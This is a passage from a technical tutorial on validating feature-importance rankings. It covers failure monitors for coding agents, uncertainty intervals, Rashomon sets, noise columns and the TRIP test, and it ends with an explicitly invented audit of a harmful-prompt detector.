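2. Compute the monitor's within-task AUROC.
3. Shuffle the feature among the attempts at each task.
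4. Compute the within-task AUROC again. The fall is the feature's importance.

Shuffling features within each task is a test inferred from the difference between pooled and within-task AUROC. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues shuffle outcomes within units, but not features, to check whether a within-task AUROC could be due to chance. Shuffling features within a task amounts to conditional permutation with the task held fixed. Features such as step count and number of tool calls are still correlated within a task, so the auditor should shuffle them together. The test also needs many repeated attempts, since only 22% to 41% of the units in their main collections had both outcomes.

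Their results for run length suggest that the difference can be large. Across pooled runs from one collection of 500 software tasks, three measures of length predicted failure better than 2,048 activations from inside the agent's language model, but within tasks their AUROC was only 0.502 to 0.503. They also cite a study by Mehtiyev and Assunção of 9,374 coding runs, in which failed runs were longer than successful ones by the same agent, but the relationship often reversed between different agents on the same task. A partial dependence plot for step count could therefore slope upwards or downwards depending on which runs are in the data.

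### Automata built from agent runs

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez et al., 2026) uses features that depend on the order of an agent's actions. The method labels each message as an activity, such as searching, editing or submitting. Each activity becomes a state in an automaton, a diagram whose arrows show which activities follow which. If an agent searches, edits, searches again and then runs the code, both searches are the same state, so searching and editing form a loop. Two thousand runs of the coding agent SWE-agent produced an automaton with only 25 states.

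For each state, the monitor records how often the run visits it, how long the messages are and how often errors occur. It also measures how surprising the run is:

$$\text{surprise}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 P(a_t\mid q_t)$$

where $T$ is the number of steps, $q_t$ is the current state and $P(a_t\mid q_t)$ is the estimated probability of the next activity. If agents run the code after 80% of edits and submit after 5%, running the code adds 0.3 bits of surprise and submitting adds 4.3. Gradient-boosted trees trained on these features had an AUROC of 0.799 for SWE-agent and between 0.703 and 0.941 on eight other datasets.

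For SWE-agent, the feature with the largest weight (0.29) is the state in which the agent submits its solution. For other datasets, Cho and colleagues describe how failed and successful runs differ on average.

| Dataset | Feature | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith (coding) | Visits to the editing loop | 8.4 | 5.1 |
| SWE-smith (coding) | Error rate when editing | 0.31 | 0.12 |
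| tau2-bench (airline) | Turns of conversation | 4.2 | 2.8 |

Task difficulty alone could produce differences of this size. Suppose every attempt at an easy task visits the editing loop four times and every attempt at a hard task visits it nine times, whether or not the attempt succeeds. If there are equal numbers of easy and hard attempts, and 10% of the easy ones and 90% of the hard ones fail, failed runs average 8.5 visits and successful runs 4.5. Frequent visits to the loop would then look like a sign that an agent is stuck, even though they don't affect the outcome of any attempt.

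The submit state is more likely to reflect the individual run, because one attempt at a task may reach it while another runs out of time. But agents probably run out of budget more often on hard tasks, and the submit state is known too late to warn of failure. The last action can also reveal the label. In a dataset of phone tasks, it was "complete" or "incomplete" and the AUROC was 1.000, so Cho and colleagues left that dataset out of their main failure-prediction results.

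The signal is more than run length, which alone had an AUROC of 0.659 on SWE-agent, compared with 0.790 for the structural features. But structure can also depend on the task, and the runs were split at random, so attempts at the same task can be in both the training and the test data. A monitor trained on one language model's runs also worked fairly well on another's, with an average AUROC of 0.786. However, all four models in that test had attempted the same tasks, so the monitor may have transferred what it learned about task difficulty.

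Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt the monitor and obtained an AUROC of 0.806 on complete SWE-agent runs, close to the published 0.799. After one turn, its AUROC was 0.565 pooled across tasks and 0.507 within tasks. They also found that measuring progress as a percentage inflates early results, because it relies on the run's final length, which is unknown until the run ends. The monitor scored 0.630 at 25% of a run, but only 0.566 after a similar number of turns chosen without knowing the final length.

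The retest shows that the monitor's early signal is mostly not about the individual run, but it does not establish what the weights mean for complete runs, which include the submit state. Runs from tau2-bench could help answer this, because models attempted each task about four times and had mixed outcomes on 29% to 41% of the units, depending on the domain. Shuffling one state's features at a time among those attempts would show which states' features help separate a failed run from a successful run of the same task.

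## How can an importance ranking be checked before anyone relies on it?

An importance ranking is an estimate that can change if an analyst shuffles the features again, tests the classifier on other prompts or retrains it. Molnar and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that many explanation methods give no measure of uncertainty. They also noted that most importance methods do not correct for multiple testing, so in a table with hundreds of features some irrelevant ones will look important by chance.

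### The shuffle, the test cases and the trained model

Variation from the random shuffle is the easiest to measure. If a score has a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points over 30 shuffles, its average has a standard error of 0.6/√30, or 0.11 points. An auditor can make this error as small as needed by shuffling more times.

More shuffles don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test cases. Suppose the test data contains 100 harmful prompts, and the invented detector catches 40 of them only because of their ethics ratings. If it misses those 40 after nearly every shuffle, all 30 shuffles will give an importance of about 40 percentage points of recall for the rating. But another sample of 100 harmful prompts might contain 33 or 46 such prompts.

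To estimate this variation, the auditor subtracts each case's loss on the intact data from its average loss over the shuffles. If $d_i$ is this difference for case $i$ and $I$ is the average difference over $n$ cases, the standard error is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-I)^2}$$

In the example, the standard error is 4.9 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30 to 50. The formula only works for metrics that give each case its own loss, which AUROC does not. For AUROC, the auditor can resample the test cases many times and recompute the importance each time.

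Retraining adds more variation, because a different training sample produces a different model. Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, distinguish a feature's importance in one trained model from its average importance across all the models the same training procedure could produce. An interval for one model is enough to describe a deployed classifier, but it is too narrow to support claims about what makes prompts harmful or about the classifier's next version.

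For these broader claims, the auditor trains the model $m$ times on different samples of the data, computes the importance each time on the cases left out, and averages the results. The variance of this average is approximately

$$\left(\frac{1}{m}+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{d=1}^{m}(I_d-\bar I)^2$$

where $I_d$ is the importance in the $d$-th model and $\bar I$ is the average. The usual formula for the variance of an average has only $1/m$ in the brackets. The other term is a correction that Nadeau and Bengio proposed for estimates of prediction error. It is necessary because the training samples overlap. Two random samples that each contain 63.2% of the data share about 63% of their cases, so their models resemble each other more than models trained on fresh data would.

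Suppose the ethics rating's importance has a standard deviation of 7.5 points over 15 retrained detectors, each trained on 63.2% of the data and tested on the rest. The correction widens the 95% interval from ±4 points to ±13.

Molnar and colleagues tested such intervals on simulated data with 1,000 cases and a curved relationship between features and outcome. The table shows how often the 95% intervals for permutation importance contained the true average over all possible models.

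| Model | Fresh data for each training run | Overlapping samples, no correction | Overlapping samples, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 95% | 21% | 59% |
| Random forest | 95% | 38% | 86% |
| Decision tree | 95% | 46% | 92% |

The corrected intervals are still somewhat too narrow, especially for the linear model. Bootstrap samples gave slightly wider intervals, which contained the true average 67% to 97% of the time. The researchers recommend about 15 training runs. Intervals from fewer than 10 runs were wide. Adding more runs made them narrower but less reliable, because new runs on the same data add little information.

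An interval can also be accurate when the importance score it estimates is misleading. If harm were most common at very low and very high perplexities, a linear detector might give perplexity almost no weight in every training run. The interval would then be narrow and close to zero, even though perplexity carries information about harm.

Molnar and colleagues used a random forest to predict heart disease in data on 918 people and computed conditional permutation importance. A single forest ranked cholesterol and the resting electrocardiogram near the top. When they averaged over 15 forests, the patient's sex and another heart measurement took those places. Only two features, the type of chest pain and the slope of a section of the electrocardiogram, had importance intervals that excluded zero. The partial dependence plot for age also became smoother, so part of a bump in the single forest's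 curve was probably due to chance in training.

*xplainfi* (2026) describes an R package that can automate these calculations. The package accepts either a trained model or a training procedure, but it offers the corrected intervals only for a training procedure because they require retraining. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) applies the same approach to mean absolute SHAP values.

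### Equally accurate models can rely on different features

Retraining the same kind of model may produce similar rankings each time even though another model, equally accurate, relies on different features. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Fisher and colleagues therefore report the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among all models that perform nearly as well as a reference model. They call this range model class reliance:

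$$\left[\min_{f\in\mathcal R(\epsilon)}\text{MR}_j(f),\ \max_{f\in\mathcal R(\epsilon)}\text{MR}_j(f)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal R(\epsilon)$, the Rashomon set, contains every model of the chosen type whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ above the reference model's. If the upper end of the range is low, no good model of that type relies much on the feature, and developers can drop it with little increase in loss. If the lower end is high, every good model of that type relies heavily on the feature.

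The range can be very wide when features are correlated. Suppose we add noise with a variance of 1 to the earlier example, where the outcome is $x_1+x_2$ and the features have a correlation of 0.9. The best linear model gives both features a coefficient of 1 and has a squared error of 1. Models with coefficients of 0.5 and 1.5, in either order, have an error of 1.05. Shuffling $x_1$ raises the error by 2 in the best model, but by 0.55 or 4.35 in the other two. An auditor who allows a 5% higher loss should therefore report a range of 0.55 to 4.35 for $x_1$.

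Fisher and colleagues also used the range to study COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. They could not inspect the tool's model, so they looked at models that predicted its scores fairly accurately and measured how much these models could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and features that stand in for them were probably not the main factors in the scores. An auditor with only a guard model's inputs and scores could do the same. The conclusion depends on assuming that at least one of the accurate imitations relies on the feature as much as the hidden model does, which nobody can check from outside.

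Calculating the exact range of importance is practical for linear models and some others, but is still an unsolved problem for neural networks. A simpler approach is to train many models with random settings, keep the good ones and report the lowest and highest importance among them. This range may be too narrow because the sample can miss extreme models. In *CASHomon Sets*, Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026) developed a more efficient search that covers several types of model at once. They found that importance can vary substantially between types, and questioned the common practice of interpreting data through only one type.

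Even within one type of model, the best-performing model can give an unrepresentative ranking. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares rankings from the single best tree with rankings from at least 10,000 nearly optimal trees. It measures agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. For the single best tree, tau was 0.71 on a diabetes dataset but −0.22 on a dataset called "bank". Using the best 100 trees raised tau to 0.89 and 0.64, so a modest number of models can make a ranking much more representative.

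*From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) plots the range of each feature's importance over 1,000 nearly optimal models and marks the average and the best model's value. Readers can then see whether the best model is typical.

### What disagreement between methods means

An auditor might try to check a ranking by computing another with a different method. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as SHAP and LIME to explain single predictions. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree.

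The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures of agreement. For example, if two top-five lists share four features, and two of those have the same rank in both, the feature agreement is 0.8 and the rank agreement is 0.4. Other measures compare the directions of the effects or the order of every pair of features.

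One study compared six methods on tables, text and images. For a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk levels from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Agreement was even lower on news articles, where the features were individual words. For most pairs, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1. However, SHAP and LIME agreed closely about which regions of an image mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

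In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

These experiments cover explanations of single predictions, so they don't show how often global rankings conflict. Two methods can also disagree without either having failed. In the earlier two-feature example, shuffling a feature and retraining without it gave very different scores, and both were correct. Agreement isn't proof of accuracy either, because impurity importance and SHAP values on training data can both overrate a source ID that is pure noise. Choosing the method that fits the question and testing it on features whose importance is known is a better check than comparing rankings.

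### Noise columns

A feature made of random numbers has a known importance of zero. An auditor can add such features to the training data, retrain the classifier and see what importance scores they receive. If a real feature scores no higher than the random ones, its score is no reason to believe it matters.

The noise should resemble the feature under test. A random column with two values is a poor baseline for a source ID with 500, because of the bias towards features with many values. Shuffling a copy of each real column before training solves this, since the copy has the same values but no relation to the label. The R package Boruta trains random forests on the real features and these copies, called shadow features, and repeatedly checks which real features score higher than the best shadow.

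Several noise columns are better than one. An irrelevant feature has a 50% chance of outscoring a single noise column of the same kind, but only a 5% chance of outscoring every one of 19 such columns. With 100 irrelevant features, about five would still outscore all 19, so a ranking of many features needs more noise columns or a stricter test.

Noise columns reveal importance that comes from overfitting or from a bias towards features with many values. They cannot reveal the effects of correlation, because a shuffled copy of a feature is not correlated with any other feature. A shortcut feature also passes the test easily, since it does predict the label in the data. Testing a deployed classifier this way requires retraining it with the noise columns, so the results describe the retrained version.

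### Measuring how far shuffled cases are from the data

The test in *TRIP* looks for the extrapolation that correlated features cause in random forests. It measures how far shuffled cases are from the training cases in the same leaves:

1. Add a baseline column of random numbers between 0 and 1 and train the forest.
2. Shuffle one feature and calculate each case's average distance from the training cases that share its leaves.
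3. Do the same after shuffling the baseline column instead.
4. Average the difference between the two distances over all cases.
5. Randomly swap the two distances within cases, recompute the average difference, and repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of these results that are more extreme than the real one.

The baseline is necessary because even harmless shuffling moves cases away from the training data. A low p-value means that the average distance after shuffling the feature differs from the average distance after shuffling an independent column. A larger distance for the feature suggests extrapolation.

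In the first simulation, two of eight features had a correlation of 0.75. Their p-values were between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the median p-value for each independent feature was well above 0.5. The test also flagged two features that were the sine and cosine of the same random angle. Their correlation is zero even though each nearly determines the other, so a correlation table would have missed them.

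In another simulation, six features formed two groups of three with correlations of 0.75 within each group, and two features were independent. Ordinary permutation importance ranked the two independent features last, but conditional permutation ranked them first. The test flagged all six correlated features. When the correlation in one group was only 0.25, that group's p-values were mostly between about 0.3 and 0.8, and its ordinary scores were slightly higher than its conditional ones.

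*TRIP* treats conditional importance as the correct answer and so overstates how much of the gap comes from extrapolation. In the example with $x_1+x_2$, the two scores are 2 and 0.38 even for a model that makes no errors on shuffled cases, so the test is better evidence that extrapolation occurs than that a particular score is wrong.

The test fails when there are many features. As their number grew from 10 to 250, in datasets of 50 to 150 cases, the p-values for correlated features rose and the test could no longer detect them. With many dimensions, all cases are about equally far apart, so changing one feature hardly affects the distances. Other distance measures did not solve the problem, and adding cases helped only slightly.

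The proposed remedy is to combine correlated features into a few weighted sums first. In a simulation, this reduced 150 features to six, and ordinary and conditional importance then largely agreed. It worked less well on 630 genes from a prostate cancer study, where some of the seven sums were still correlated. An auditor should also put all features on a common scale before applying the test. Otherwise, character counts in the thousands would affect the distances far more than ratings from 1 to 5.

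### An audit of the invented detector

The results in this example are invented. The detector is a random forest, and all 500 harmful prompts come from 25 of the 500 sources. The auditor has the data and the training code, and wants to know which features help the detector catch attacks from new sources. Anyone who controls the model or the data can make explanations misleading, so the auditor retrains the detector instead of relying on the developers' charts.

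The auditor starts with correlations and puts character count and token count in one length group. TRIP gives both a p-value of 0.0001 when shuffled separately, which confirms that the auditor should shuffle them together. No other pair has a correlation above 0.3. (For a monitor of agents, the auditor would also shuffle features only among attempts at the same task.)

The auditor next compares two ways of splitting the data. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless prompts, the detector catches 98% of harmful prompts after a random split but only 52% when the test prompts come from new sources. The auditor then removes the source ID and retrains. The new detector catches 83% after a random split and 78% on new sources. The remaining gap suggests that other features still reveal something about the source, but the new detector is much better at catching harmful prompts from new sources.

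The auditor then adds two noise columns, a shuffled copy of perplexity and a shuffled copy of the ethics rating. The auditor trains the detector 15 times, each time on a random 63.2% of the sources, and tests it on the rest. Each source's prompts are kept together because they may resemble each other and contain less information than the same number of independent prompts.

The auditor checks whether the feature ranking differs across models by training random forests, gradient-boosted trees and logistic regressions with various settings. Forty of these models have a loss within 5% of the lowest.

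| Feature | Share of impurity importance | Fall in recall when shuffled (95% interval) | Range over 40 good models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics rating | 31% | 31 points (18 to 44) | 22 to 38 |
| Perplexity | 29% | 14 points (3 to 25) | 4 to 25 |
| Length group | 27% | 6 points (−5 to 17) | 0 to 19 |
| Noise with many values | 11% | 0 points (−1 to 1) | −1 to 1 |
| Noise with few values | 2% | 0 points (−1 to 1) | −1 to 1 |

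Impurity importance gives the three real features almost equal shares, but it also gives 11% to a column of noise, so the auditor disregards it and uses the fall in recall instead. The ethics rating matters in every good model. Perplexity also helps, although some good models hardly use it. Some good models don't use length at all.

The intervals for the rating and perplexity overlap, but both scores come from the same 15 detectors, so the auditor can compare them within each detector. The rating scores higher than perplexity in all 15, which supports ranking it first despite the overlap. Perplexity scores higher than length in only 10, so the auditor reports no order between those two.

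The last check is to plant a shortcut in the data and see whether the method detects it. In a copy of the data, the auditor adds the same ten polite sentences to 80% of the harmful prompts and 5% of the harmless ones, recomputes the features and retrains the detector. Length should become much more important. Perplexity may too, because fluent sentences lower the perplexity of a prompt that contains gibberish.

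The auditor must first confirm that the new detector uses the planted shortcut, since a faithful method should assign no importance to a shortcut the model doesn't use. The detector's recall on harmful prompts without the added sentences falls from 78% to 45%, so it relies on the padding. Shuffling the length group in test data padded the same way lowers recall by 41 points, compared with 6 before, so the method has found the shortcut.

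As a control, the auditor pads 20% of the harmful prompts and 20% of the harmless ones, so that padding is unrelated to harm. The importance of length is then 7 points, close to its original value. The method therefore doesn't flag a common but uninformative pattern as a shortcut.

Repeating the test with a weaker shortcut shows how small a shortcut the method can detect. When the auditor pads only 15% of the harmful prompts and 5% of the harmless ones, the importance of length rises to 9 points, which is well within the original interval of −5 to 17. The audit could therefore miss a real shortcut of that strength, and the auditor's report should state this limit next to the ranking.
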